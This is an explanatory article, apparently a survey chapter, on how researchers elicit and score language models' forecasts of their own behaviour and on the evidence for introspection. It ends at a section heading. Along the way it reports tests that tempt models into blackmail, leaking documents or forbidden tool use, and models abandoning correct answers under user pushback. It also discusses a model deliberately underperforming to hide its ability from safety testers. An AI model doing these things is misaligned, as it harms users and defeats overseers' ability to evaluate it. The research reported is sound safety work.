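# How AI models forecast their own future behaviour, and what polls of model predictions can and cannot show

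## How a forecast is obtained from a language model and scored

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, and given any text, the trained model assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. People ask them to forecast what they will output next, how often they would break a rule under pressure, or whether AI will end badly for humanity. The answer is usually a percentage. Researchers can get that percentage in half a dozen ways, which may give different results, and only some of these forecasts can be checked against a correct answer. To interpret a result, readers need to know how the researchers got the number and what they compared it with.

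### How a model produces an answer

A model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text before the next step. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) write this as a policy π(a|s), the probability of the next token a given the text so far, s. One complete answer to one prompt is a *draw*, or run. Because the tokens are picked at random, two draws from the same prompt can differ, so the answer to "what would this model do here?" is strictly a set of probabilities.

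*Temperature* controls how random the choice of token is. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to one. If a model puts 55% on "Heads" and 45% on "Tails", sampling at T = 1 follows those probabilities. At T = 0.2, "Heads" comes up 73% of the time. At T = 0, the software always picks the most likely token, so "Heads" comes up every time. *Heads or Tails* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a slight lean in the probabilities produces "Heads" for every prompt. Anyone who saw only the answers at T = 0 would think the model was certain, even though its probabilities were nearly even.

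A *system prompt* is text that a service's operator places before the user's message, usually to assign the model a role or set rules. Users normally don't see it, and it can change every answer that follows. A *reasoning setting* controls how much reasoning the model writes before its final answer, from none to many pages. The model generates this reasoning as ordinary text and continues from it to the final answer, so two draws with different reasoning can reach different answers.

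Experimenters can no longer fix all of these settings themselves on some 2026 models. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, warns that Claude Sonnet 5 silently ignores any temperature a user sends. *Adaptive thinking*, a documentation page for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, lists several models, including Claude Fable 5.1, that return an error if a user tries to switch reasoning off. The old routine of zero temperature and no reasoning therefore no longer works on these models, and a researcher may not notice when a setting is silently ignored.

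A model's *training cutoff* is the date its training text ends. If an event happened before the cutoff, the model may recall the outcome rather than forecast it. To address this, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested models with cutoffs in July 2024 or earlier on 100 questions that resolved in December 2024. A model with web access would need stricter handling, since it can look up outcomes.

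A model's output also depends on two rounds of training. In *pre-training*, it learns to predict the next token across an enormous range of human writing, including a great deal about AI, such as news stories, science fiction and expert surveys. In *post-training*, the developer promotes some kinds of response and suppresses others. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that pre-training leaves a model able to simulate many characters, and that post-training then selects and refines one of them, the "Assistant". Anthropic, the developer of Claude, compares a conversation with a chatbot to talking with a character in a story that the AI generates. This account is a hypothesis, though one with evidence behind it. If it is right, a model answers a question addressed to "you" as such a character plausibly would.

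The reply may also be accurate. But Blandfort and Pawar (2026) point out in *Strangers to Themselves* that neither round of training rewards a model for keeping track of its own tendencies. Any accuracy must come from something else, so people test whether such replies are accurate.

### Three things to forecast

The narrowest thing a model can be asked to forecast is its own next output. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) showed models a prompt, such as the opening words of a sentence about 1931, and asked what the second character of their response to it would have been. They then ran the prompt alone in a separate conversation, at temperature 0, and compared the output with the forecast. In their example, the output is "Kingdom of Nejd", so the correct forecast is "i".

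Binder and colleagues asked about a property of the output because a model asked for the output itself could ignore the hypothetical and answer the original prompt. They also allowed no written reasoning. Naphade and colleagues impose the same ban and explain that a model allowed to write could produce the answer first and then check it for the property. Forecasts also need to beat the score from always guessing the most common result. If a model completes number sequences with an even number 80% of the time, a forecaster who always guesses "even" scores 80% without knowing anything about the particular prompt.

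A wider target is the model's conduct across situations. Blandfort and Pawar typically describe a setting and ask the model in how many of 100 similar situations it would abandon a correct answer because the user insisted on a different one. They compare its forecast with a measured rate. To get that rate, they put up to 20 exam questions per subject to the model, pushed back on the answers it got right, and counted how many it gave up. They repeated this for each subject, so the model has a series of rates to predict. These rates are *measured behaviour*, as opposed to the model's description of its behaviour.

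The third target is the world outside the model. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models how probable it is that advances in AI will wipe out humanity or permanently disempower it. Their answers cannot be scored, because the event has not happened and nobody would be scoring forecasts if it did. Other questions about the world resolve within weeks, such as "Will X declare bankruptcy in 2024?", from the set that Schoenegger and colleagues used.

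Success on one of these targets is no evidence of success on another. A model that reads a prompt already performs the computation that determines its first few tokens. Binder and colleagues suggest that a self-predicting model might run this computation internally and then inspect the result, which they call self-simulation. On Blandfort and Pawar's reading, a rate of caving across hundreds of conversations exists only as a pattern over many runs, so no single pass through the model contains it for the model to inspect. Self-simulation would also not help a model predict the future of AI, which depends on companies, governments and machines that do not exist yet.

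### Ways to get a number

*Elicitation* is the whole procedure a researcher uses to get a forecast. It covers the wording, the answer format, the settings and the number of answers sampled. The simplest procedure is to ask the model for a probability and read its answer. For example, the baseline prompt of Schoenegger and colleagues contains only the question and a request for an estimate between 0% and 100%, in the form "Forecast: X%".

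A language model writes its forecast as text, and the numbers it writes tend to cluster, so the scale is coarser than it looks. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) reviews earlier findings that models' stated confidence in their own answers mostly falls between 80% and 100%, and mostly on multiples of 5. Forecasts of events cluster lower, with the typical forecast near 50% in the data of Schoenegger and colleagues.

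As one repair, *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) uses the probabilities the model assigns to the digits. If a model would write "70" with probability 0.6 and "80" with probability 0.4, one can record the weighted average, 74%, instead of whichever number the model happens to write. For a second repair, Jhang had models list five candidate estimates, each with a weight, and took the weighted mean. In all 15 set-ups, this reduced the share of answers at the very ends of the scale, by 6.5 to 39 percentage points.

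When the answer is a single token, the forecast can be read from the model's token probabilities without asking it for a number. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) does this for multiple-choice questions. It takes the probabilities of A, B, C and D at the position where the answer letter belongs, ignores every other token, and rescales the four to sum to 100%. If they are 0.30, 0.15, 0.03 and 0.02, dividing each by their sum of 0.5 gives 60%, 30%, 6% and 4%.

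An answer of several tokens needs a rule for combining their probabilities. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) takes the geometric mean, so that length alone does not lower the score. For example, two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 give √0.36 = 0.6. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) applies a similar average to forecasting questions, alongside a stated rating from 1 to 10. Such an average measures how much probability the model assigns to the words of its answer, so a firm "No" scores high even when the event is very unlikely.

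Token probabilities look like a direct view of the model's uncertainty, and in a sense they are. But they have awkward properties:

- Many services reveal the probabilities of only the few likeliest tokens. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, calculated that a full reading over 300 airports, whose codes take several tokens each, would need between 300 and 900 separate computations.
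- The probability belongs to the answer in its context. Kim and Kang scored identical answers after different preceding text. After a bare question the average token score was 0.15. After the prompt that had originally produced the answers, it was 0.73.
- Written reasoning changes what the number refers to. Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping Against All Odds*, note that once a model has argued its way to an answer, the token probability is conditional on that argument. A model might reason to "Yes" in half its draws and to "No" in the other half, and be nearly certain at the end of each.

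Counting avoids the access problem. The researcher sends the same prompt many times and records how often each answer comes back, so seven "Yes" answers in ten draws give 70%. This also captures the effect of reasoning, because the model reasons afresh in each draw. Naphade and colleagues ran each of their ethical dilemmas ten times with written reasoning to find how often a model chose one action over the other. They then had the same model predict its choice with no reasoning allowed. It is easy to confuse two uses of the count. In this study it was the outcome against which the prediction was scored, but in a poll of models on a yes-or-no question about the future, it would be the forecast.

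*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) describes a variant that uses less compute, in which the model writes 30 answers in a single response. Each answer can depend on the ones before it, so these are not 30 separate draws.

Some prompts ask for an interval as well as a best estimate. Kauk asked for a probability and then for two bounds, such that the model is 90% confident the probability lies between them. An interval for next year's rainfall can be checked, because over many forecasts 90% of the intervals should contain the true figure. It is much less clear what would count as a correct interval around the probability of a one-off event. The event either happens or doesn't, and neither outcome falls inside or outside "3% to 25%", so the interval cannot be checked in the same way. Such intervals can still show that one model hedges more widely than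 another.

In a *forced choice*, the model picks one option from a list instead of giving percentages. Kauk's prompt also has the model pick the most likely cause of a catastrophe from four options, shuffled on every call. The answers are simple to tabulate but don't show how strong the preference is, since a 51% favourite and a 99% favourite produce the same reply. The model also can't give an answer that the researcher didn't think to include.

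In a *paired comparison*, the model is given two situations and must pick the one in which it would be more likely to take some action. Blandfort and Pawar ran each comparison an even number of times and swapped the order of the situations in half the runs. Enough comparisons produce a ranking of situations from riskiest to safest, but not an estimate of how often the model would take the action in each. The model never has to state an incriminating rate, which may be an advantage when the action is lying or blackmail.

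They also used a less direct method from survey research, the *list experiment*. The model is given a list of behaviours and reports how many it would engage in, without saying which ones. Only some runs include the sensitive behaviour on the list. If the average count is 2.1 without it and 2.4 with it, the implied rate of the sensitive behaviour is 30%.

All of these can work from a bare description of the situation. The researcher can also supply more. Blandfort and Pawar gave models their own measured rates in other situations as examples, and in a separate condition showed them the exact test items. In that condition the model predicts its outcome on one item at a time, and the average over as many as 20 items becomes the forecast for the situation. (They set the temperature to 0 for such questions. One of their models was Claude Sonnet 5, reached through OpenRouter, so going by OpenRouter's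 notice the setting had no effect there.)

Giving a model more information makes forecasting easier, but it also makes a good forecast weaker evidence that the model knows something about itself. A model shown the test question might predict well because it can see that the question is hard, which any competent reader could do. Blandfort and Pawar therefore used two controls. They asked the same forecasting question about "capable AI agents in general" (the *generic-agent question*), and they gave the same records to a different model. If a model has *privileged access*, meaning that it knows something about itself that an outsider with the same records does not, its forecasts about itself should beat both controls.

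### Why two methods disagree about the same model

Nothing in the way a model works forces all these procedures to measure a single underlying probability, even noisily. Each procedure uses a different prompt, which has its own set of token probabilities. The model computes the probability of the token "Yes" after one prompt separately from the digits that follow "Forecast:" after another, and the two match only if training happened to make them match.

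Huang and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model, to name one destination for a traveller leaving Indianapolis. At temperature 0.2 it named Chicago O'Hare in all 300 draws. Even at temperature 1 it named O'Hare 97% of the time and Chicago's other airport, Midway, the rest of the time. But when they asked it to write out a probability for each possible destination, it spread the probabilities over about 35 airports.

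Neither result is necessarily a mistake. If O'Hare is the most likely destination with, say, a fifth of the traffic, someone who must name one airport should name O'Hare every time. Similarly, a model that writes "60%" when asked for a probability may well answer "Yes" in all 100 draws when asked for a prediction. A researcher who reads that count as a probability will report 100% instead of 60%.

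Llama-3.1-70B could recognise the frequencies a biased coin produces but could not generate them, even when that was the task. Xiao and colleagues showed the model sets of 100 flips and asked whether a coin with a given bias had produced them, which it judged well. They then told it to act as the coin by outputting 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Over 101 values of p, with 100 draws at each, the frequency of ones differed from p by about 25 percentage points on average.

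No method is best in every case. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* got better results from token probabilities in preliminary tests, but cites earlier comparisons whose results varied by model and task. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* prefers stated distributions, because token probabilities concentrate on a few answers far more than human opinion does. Kim and Kang found that in 8 of their 20 pairings of model and question set, the better of the two methods changed when they read the token probabilities in a different context. It is sensible to choose the method that measures what one wants to know, such as counting how often a model does something to forecast how often it will do it.

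### Scoring a forecast

For events that either happen or don't, the usual measure is the *Brier score*, the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome:

BS = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the forecast probability for question i, oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and N is the number of questions. A lower score is better. Suppose a model gives 90% to an event that happens, and 70% and 20% to two events that do not. The squared errors are 0.01, 0.49 and 0.04, and their mean is 0.18. Nearly all of that comes from the 70% forecast, because squaring gives large errors more weight.

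A Brier score needs a reference point, such as the 0.25 that a forecaster gets by answering 50% to every question. The four models that Schoenegger and colleagues compared in their first experiment, all from 2024, did only somewhat better, with average scores between 0.208 and 0.227. Scores also depend on the difficulty of the questions. If an event occurs one time in ten, a forecaster who always says 0% scores 0.10, which is much better than 0.25 but worse than the 0.09 they would get by always saying 10%.

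*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. To measure it, researchers sort forecasts into bins by stated probability and compare that probability with the share of forecasts in the bin that were right. Suppose a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence, of which seven are right, and ten at 60%, of which six are right. The gaps are 20 and 0 percentage points. The *expected calibration error* is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. In this example it is 10 points.

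A forecaster can be well calibrated without any insight into individual cases. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. So researchers also measure how well a forecaster can tell cases apart. Kim and Kang use the probability that a right answer received higher confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. In their tests, stated confidence reached 0.70, while token probabilities reached 0.57 or 0.76, depending on the preceding text.

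When the target is a series of rates, such as how often a model does something in different situations, the corresponding measure is the *correlation* between predicted and measured rates. The Pearson correlation, r, measures how closely the two sets of rates rise and fall together, relative to their own averages. It runs from −1 to +1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. The table below shows invented figures for how often a model gives in to pushback in four subjects, along with two forecasters' predictions.

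| Subject | Measured rate | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Biology | 5% | 0% | 20% |
| Law | 10% | 0% | 20% |
| Physics | 25% | 0% | 30% |
| Average absolute error | | 10 points | 10 points |
| Correlation with measured rates | | undefined | 0.94 |

Forecaster B's predictions average 20 and differ from that average by −10, 0, 0 and +10. The measured rates average 10 and differ from it by −10, −5, 0 and +15. Multiplying each pair of differences and adding the products gives 250. The squared differences sum to 200 for the predictions and 350 for the rates, so the correlation is 250 / √(200 × 350), or about 0.94. Forecaster A always predicts the same rate, so its differences are all zero and the formula divides by zero. Blandfort and Pawar score such a forecast as 0.

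The two forecasters have the same average error. But B identifies physics as the subject where caving is most likely and history as the one where it is least likely, while A always answers 0% and so gives no guidance. If caving were even rarer, A would have the lower average error but be just as uninformative.

Real models behave like forecaster A. In Blandfort and Pawar's pushback test, models asked directly about their own behaviour almost always denied that they would cave, and their forecasts fell short of the measured rates by an average of only 8 percentage points. In PropensityBench, which tests whether an AI agent under mounting pressure will use a forbidden tool, every model predicted 0% throughout, and the average shortfall was 42 points. The forecasts were equally uninformative in both tests, and the error was smaller in the pushback test only because models did not cave very often.

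The choice of score can change which method looks better. Across all nine tests, the direct question about the model itself had a slightly smaller average error than the generic-agent question, 25 points against 27, but the generic-agent question was better at ranking situations, with a correlation of 0.16 against 0.04.

Correlation ignores the level of the forecasts, so a forecaster who is 40 points too high everywhere can still score a perfect 1. Noise in the measured rates also lowers the correlation, because 20 test questions give only a rough estimate of a rate. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimate for each test the highest correlation that a perfect forecaster could reach, and drop the cases where the measurements are too noisy to rank. They also drop cases where the measured rate is the same in every condition, because correlation is then undefined. For example, one test tempts models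 into blackmail, leaking documents or letting someone die, and GPT-5.5 took the harmful action in none of its 24 conditions. A forecast of 0% for every condition matches that result exactly but has no defined correlation.

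## Tests in which a model predicts its own next answer or score

A forecast about a single answer is easy to check, because the researcher only has to run the prompt and compare. Much of the debate over whether language models have any self-knowledge therefore relies on such forecasts. Researchers may ask a model to predict a feature of its answer, such as the second letter, or whether the answer will be correct.

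### Training a model to predict itself

Binder and colleagues put many questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, all now several generations old. Besides the question about the second letter of "Kingdom of Nejd", they asked each model whether it would continue a number sequence with an even number, or whether it would pick the more wealth-seeking of two options. As released, the models did about as well as someone who always guesses the most common result.

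The researchers then *fine-tuned* each model, meaning they continued its training on a narrow set of examples. The examples were 30,000 questions about what the model would say, each paired with the correct answer, derived from what it had actually said. They used six datasets for training and six others for testing, but the model had to predict the same features in both. For example, a model might train on predicting the second letters of its Wikipedia completions and then be tested on predicting the second letters of the animal names it produces. GPT-4o's accuracy on the test datasets rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

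This improvement alone is not evidence of self-knowledge, because anyone who studied 30,000 examples of a model's answers might learn to predict it. Binder and colleagues therefore trained a second model on the same examples and tested how well each model predicted the first. They also ran the test with the roles swapped, in case one model was simply the better forecaster.

| Forecaster | Accuracy in predicting Llama 70B | Accuracy in predicting GPT-4o |
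|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, trained on the target's answers | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o, trained on the target's answers | 31.8% | 49.4% |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model could. More data did not close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples. But GPT-3.5's advantage was only 0.8 percentage points, and the most accurate model was still wrong about half the time.

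The trained models' predictions also reflected the probabilities of their less likely answers. Suppose a model asked for an animal says "cat" in 60% of draws, "bear" in 30% and "bat" in 10%. The second letter is "a" in 70% of draws, so a well-calibrated forecaster would predict "a" 70% of the time. Training had used only answers at temperature 0, which carry no information about the less likely answers. Yet on lists of animals, training Llama on its own answers cut its average deviation from 23.0 to 8.7, whereas training one model on the other's answers reduced it only to 21.3.

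In a further test, Binder and colleagues checked whether the model's predictions would follow a change in its behaviour. They took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no further training in self-prediction. This changed GPT-4o's own answers, including on prompts outside the 1,000. Where its answer had changed, its prediction matched the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorised facts about itself should have kept predicting its old answers.

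### The argument for privileged access

The second model saw the same examples of the first model's behaviour, and the first model predicts itself better whichever of the two is more capable. Neither evidence nor ability can therefore explain the gap. The obvious remaining explanation is that the first model draws on its own internal workings, which the second model lacks.

Binder and colleagues define a model as introspecting on a fact if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given the first model's training data, does not. They could not give the stronger model all of that data, so they assume that examples of the first model's behaviour can roughly substitute for it.

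The inference is reasonable, but the access to its own workings that a model needs here may be very limited. Suppose a prompt lists three countries and asks for a fourth. A model asked for the third letter of the answer it would give can think of a fourth country and report that country's third letter. Nothing in this procedure refers to the model. A second model that uses the same procedure to predict the first model's answer gets it wrong when it thinks of a different country. On this reading, fine-tuning taught the models to treat "suppose you were asked" as an instruction to answer the question and then take one more step.

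The other two results fit this reading just as well. A model that works this way would reproduce its own spread of answers, because each forecast starts from a fresh answer. Its forecasts would also change with its behaviour after later fine-tuning. Binder and colleagues themselves suggest a similar mechanism, self-simulation, although they stress that the extra step is nontrivial and that the model must do it silently. Part of the dispute is over whether to call this introspection.

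This mechanism implies that models should fail to predict longer outputs, because a model that has to finish the computation before it writes anything can manage one word but not a film review. As expected, the trained models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when asked for the sentiment of a review they would write, the name of the main character in their story, or the length of their response.

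Models also had no advantage in predicting whether they would abandon an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama trained on its own record reached 74.5% accuracy, against 50% for guessing, but GPT-4o trained on Llama's record reached 76.5%. We would expect this if both models were learning a pattern from examples and neither was introspecting. Blandfort and Pawar later found in four model families that training improves a model's forecasts about single prompts but not its knowledge of how it behaves across situations.

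A second objection is that models showed little of this ability before training. If a model has privileged access, why does it take thousands of examples to appear? Binder and colleagues can answer that training draws out an existing capacity, and they found that training on a model's own answers improved forecasts much more than training on another model's. But ordinary chatbots have not had this training, so the objection matters when people ask them what they would do, even if that answer is right.

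### Asking models as they come

In *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025) tested 15 models, including OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, without giving them any special training. They built three tests and gave 50% as the score expected from guessing on each.

In the first test, a model lists five words it associates with a target word. In a separate session, it labels each word in a set of candidates as listed or not listed. The best model, o4-mini, got 63% of the candidates right. The models labelled far too many words as listed. The result is even weaker than it looks, because most candidates were not on the lists and labelling every word "not listed" would have scored above 50%.

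The second test used about 1,000 requests, some of which models are supposed to refuse. The model first predicted whether it would provide an answer. It then received the request in a second session, and in a third it judged whether its reply was an answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 32%, far below chance, perhaps partly because Ezra and colleagues counted replies in the wrong format as errors. For nearly all the models, most errors were cases in which the model predicted a refusal and then complied.

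In the third test, a model sees four exam questions with their correct answers and sorts the questions from easiest to hardest for itself. The researchers take the true order from the model's performance, placing questions it gets right before those it gets wrong, and short answers before long ones. They count the pairs that the model put in the right order. If the true order is 1, 2, 3, 4 and the model predicts 1, 4, 2, 3, it has four of the six pairs right.

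Large models scored around 70% on this and small ones around 60%. The four reasoning models ranked the exam questions no better than their four non-reasoning counterparts (68.3% against 68.7%), although they answered more of the questions correctly (88.2% against 80.1%). This is a little surprising, because a reasoning model can try the questions before it ranks them.

Ezra and colleagues also asked each model to write a multiple-choice question that it would probably get wrong. One small Llama model wrote "What is the capital of France?" and explained that it might choose Berlin. It then answered correctly, and the larger models did much the same with harder trivia. None of the models wrote a question it could not answer, such as one asking when it had generated the question.

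These tests had no second model as a forecaster, so they measure accuracy and can't show whether any of it came from privileged access.

Naphade and colleagues did include other models, ones released up to late 2025, and they reached a more favourable verdict. Besides the ethical dilemmas, they set three tasks:

- The model predicts one particular word of its coming response, anywhere from the first to the tenth. Scores ran from 38.2% to 60.4%.
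- The model sees one of its own responses and five wordings of a question, and picks the wording that produced it. Guessing would give 20%. Most models scored between 36% and 47%, and Grok 4.1 Fast reached 61%.
- The model writes ten indirect clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy of the same model tries to guess the word. Every model scored above 90%, so the task hardly separates them.

They then had the models forecast one another. Without fine-tuning, models on average predicted themselves better than their peers predicted them (p = 0.021). This may not supply the missing evidence for untrained models, because the control is weaker than the one Binder and colleagues used. The peers had not studied thousands of the target's answers, so a model may beat them merely because the same word preferences shape both its guess and its response.

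The ethical dilemmas are a harder case for the sceptic, because there the model forecasts a choice that it makes only after pages of reasoning. Let p be the model's probabilities of choosing action A or B after written reasoning, and p′ its forecast of them. Naphade and colleagues also had the model choose on the spot, which gives a third set, p*, that they call its gut answer. They measured how far p′ and p* each lay from p with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

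KL(p ‖ q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The divergence is zero when the two sets match and grows as they differ. Suppose the model picks A in 90% of runs with reasoning, its gut answer gives A 50%, and its forecast gives A 80%. The divergence is 0.37 for the gut answer and 0.04 for the forecast, so the forecast is much closer to what the model picks after reasoning. Naphade and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's forecasts were also closer than its gut answers. They conclude that the model has hidden access to its long-term decisions.

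To explain the gap, Naphade and colleagues examined the internals of a smaller open model, Qwen3-32B. As a language model processes each token, it gives a weight to every earlier token, which is called *attention*. The forecast and the gut answer diverged at the model's 60th layer, where the request for a forecast spread attention more widely over the text of the dilemma. They call this effect attention diffusion. When they put this wider attention pattern into the gut-answer run, it accounted for 23.9% of the shift between the two answers.

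The paper suggests that wider attention helps the model read the dilemma more broadly and carefully, as written reasoning would. That seems plausible, but it is an odd basis for a claim about introspection, because a model that reads the dilemma more carefully will give an answer closer to its considered choice without using any information about itself. Asking it what a careful person would choose might move its answer just as far. Roughly three quarters of the shift also remains unexplained.

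Another experiment by Naphade and colleagues supports a modest interpretation. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 500 questions to begin each answer with an arbitrary word from a list of 50. The training included no questions about the model itself, yet afterwards the model was better at answering "What will my first word likely be?" The learned link from prompt to word had carried over to a question about the word. The researchers suggest that this may explain how ordinary training gives models some ability to predict their own behaviour.

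Other researchers look for introspection more directly through *concept injection*, in which they add the internal pattern for a concept to a running model and ask the model whether it notices anything. Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, repeated such experiments on a wide range of models and calls the results "fairly messy". Shiller finds that explanations other than introspection can account for much of the effect in models with public weights. The strongest candidates for introspection are the leading companies' own models, which outsiders can't examine this way.

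### Forecasting whether an answer will be right

A model's first word depends only on the model and its prompt, but whether its answer is correct also depends on the facts, to which the model has no separate access. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues gave the problem of predicting correctness its standard form by training models to estimate, before answering a factual question, their chance of answering correctly. They got better forecasts by reading a number from the model's internal state than by training it to write one. They also compared models' forecasts about themselves with forecasts by a second model. Binder and colleagues describe the results as mixed but generally favourable to self-knowledge in models of the GPT-3 generation.

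What such training teaches is the subject of Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*. They gave ten small open models factual multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic, and computed two figures for each question from the probabilities of the options. *Accuracy* is the probability on the correct option. *Output consistency* is how concentrated the probabilities are, whichever option they favour:

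consistency = 1 − H / log M

M is the number of options. H is the entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is zero if one option has all the probability and highest if the options share it equally. A model that gives 25% to each of four options has a consistency of 0. A model that puts 97% on one wrong option and 1% on each of the other three has a consistency of 0.88 and an accuracy of 0.01.

Before training, the models' written estimates had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics that the training had left out. Some of this increase may come from a change of method, because the later forecasts came from a *probe*, a simple formula that turns the model's internal state into a number. The training also left the network unable to answer questions, so an altered copy was forecasting the original model's accuracy.

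Yax and colleagues then checked whether the forecasts followed consistency or accuracy more closely. On medical questions, the forecasts of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, had a correlation of 0.94 with its consistency and 0.81 with its accuracy. Its forecasts were high for many questions that it nearly always got wrong, and they never fell below 25%, the rate for guessing. On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, the correlation was higher with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). But when models trained on arithmetic were tested on science or medicine, their forecasts again followed consistency more closely.

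So the training taught the model how well it does on familiar kinds of question, which an outside observer could also work out, and how to sense how settled its answer is. Only the second skill carries over to new subjects. It is useful because settled answers are more often right, but a model can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, so the skill fails when a warning would be most useful. Yax and colleagues call the first skill third-person and the second first-person. The labels fit, though the researchers didn't test whether a second model could learn to predict from outside how settled the first model's answers are.

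These models were small enough to run on one processor and answered questions without reasoning, but larger models doing practical work also mispredict their own performance. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before attempting it. Every model predicted a higher success rate than it achieved. Most were still better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except within the Claude family.

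The researchers then ran a test in which overconfidence could lose the model money. The model received nine offers of programming work, one at a time, and could decline any of them. It earned $1 for each accepted task it completed and lost $1 for each one it failed, and it saw the result before the next offer. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could do half of them. Accepting every offer would therefore earn nothing on average, while accepting only the tasks it could do would earn an average of 50 cents per offer.

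GPT-4.1 kept accepting offers at almost the same rate and made roughly no profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cut its acceptances to about half by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. It had become more cautious about all the tasks but no better at telling which ones it could do. Even after repeated failures, every model still put its average chance of success above 50%. The models' decisions were sensible given the chances they stated, which suggests that these estimates reflect whatever guides the decisions but are too high.

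Barkan and colleagues tested whether models' forecasts improve during longer tasks, which give models a better opportunity to correct themselves. They had ten models repair faults in real software, with up to 70 actions per task, and asked for a new estimate of success after each action. Most models' forecasts did not improve as they worked, though the researchers had expected them to. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, because their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve and then rose gradually on tasks they would fail. Only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten, became much less overconfident. Models with written reasoning did no better than the rest, and sometimes did worse.

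Overconfidence could make it harder for a model to hide its ability from safety testers. To score 50% on purpose, for example, a model would have to know which questions it could answer. An overconfident model would fail some questions on purpose and others by accident, so it would score well below its target. Barkan and colleagues think testers would probably notice.

The newest models in that study were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025. *LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, 2026), which describes a quick experiment and was published on 5 December, finds the opposite error in recent models, which underestimated their general ability. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, and the much smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 gave themselves similar scores on the Epoch Capability Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale.

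Without a system prompt identifying them, the models could name their family, such as Claude or ChatGPT, but not their size or version. Some models get even the family wrong. In *who do llms self identify as*, about 8% of answers to short questions gave the wrong name, most often ChatGPT or Claude.

The two errors are compatible. Barkan and colleagues asked about a task that the model could see, and Variengien asked how the model ranks overall. To estimate its overall rank, a model may rely on descriptions of AI systems in its training text, most of which were written before the model existed. Variengien suggests something like this. The models barely changed their estimates when they had web access and could write code to test themselves. Most of the changes came when a model worked out its training cutoff and concluded that it must have been released later. The models had solved millions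 of very hard problems in training but seemed to have no memory of doing so.

### Reading the forecast from outside

A model's internal state can hold information about its future behaviour even when the model's own forecasts are poor. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B multiple-choice questions and had it write an explanation before choosing an answer. They trained a probe to predict that answer from the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt, before it had written anything. The probe beat chance on all eight sets of questions.

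They also set a confidence threshold, chosen on separate data so that about 90% of the probe's predictions above it would be correct. On 27 datasets, they used the probe's prediction when it met the threshold and otherwise let the model finish. This reduced computation by 65% on average and lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points.

The same method also predicted other behaviour. On a mixture of harmful and harmless requests, the probe made confident predictions about whether the model would refuse in 83% of cases, and more than 90% of those predictions were right. It could sometimes predict that a response would break the required format. It did worse when responses were long, and it failed to predict whether an answer would be correct. Models show both limits when they forecast their own behaviour, and the second fits the finding of Yax and colleagues that confident errors are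 hard to detect from within.

Despite the paper's title, the forecasts come from a separate classifier that Ashok and May trained on hundreds or thousands of labelled examples. For the model to make the same forecasts in words, its later layers would have to detect the relevant pattern and use it to answer a question about the model, which ordinary training does little to encourage. The classifier could therefore detect a pattern that the model cannot report.

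The probe's forecast and the model's own forecast also come from different prompts. The probe reads the model's internal state as it processes the request. A model asked "would you refuse this?" is processing another prompt that only mentions the request, so its state may be quite different. Fine-tuning of the kind that Binder and colleagues used may teach the model to connect such a question to how it would respond to the request itself, at least for answers of about a word. Without that fine-tuning, a developer with access to the model's internal state can probably learn more about whether it is about to refuse from a probe than by asking it.

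## Comparisons of what models say they would do with what they do

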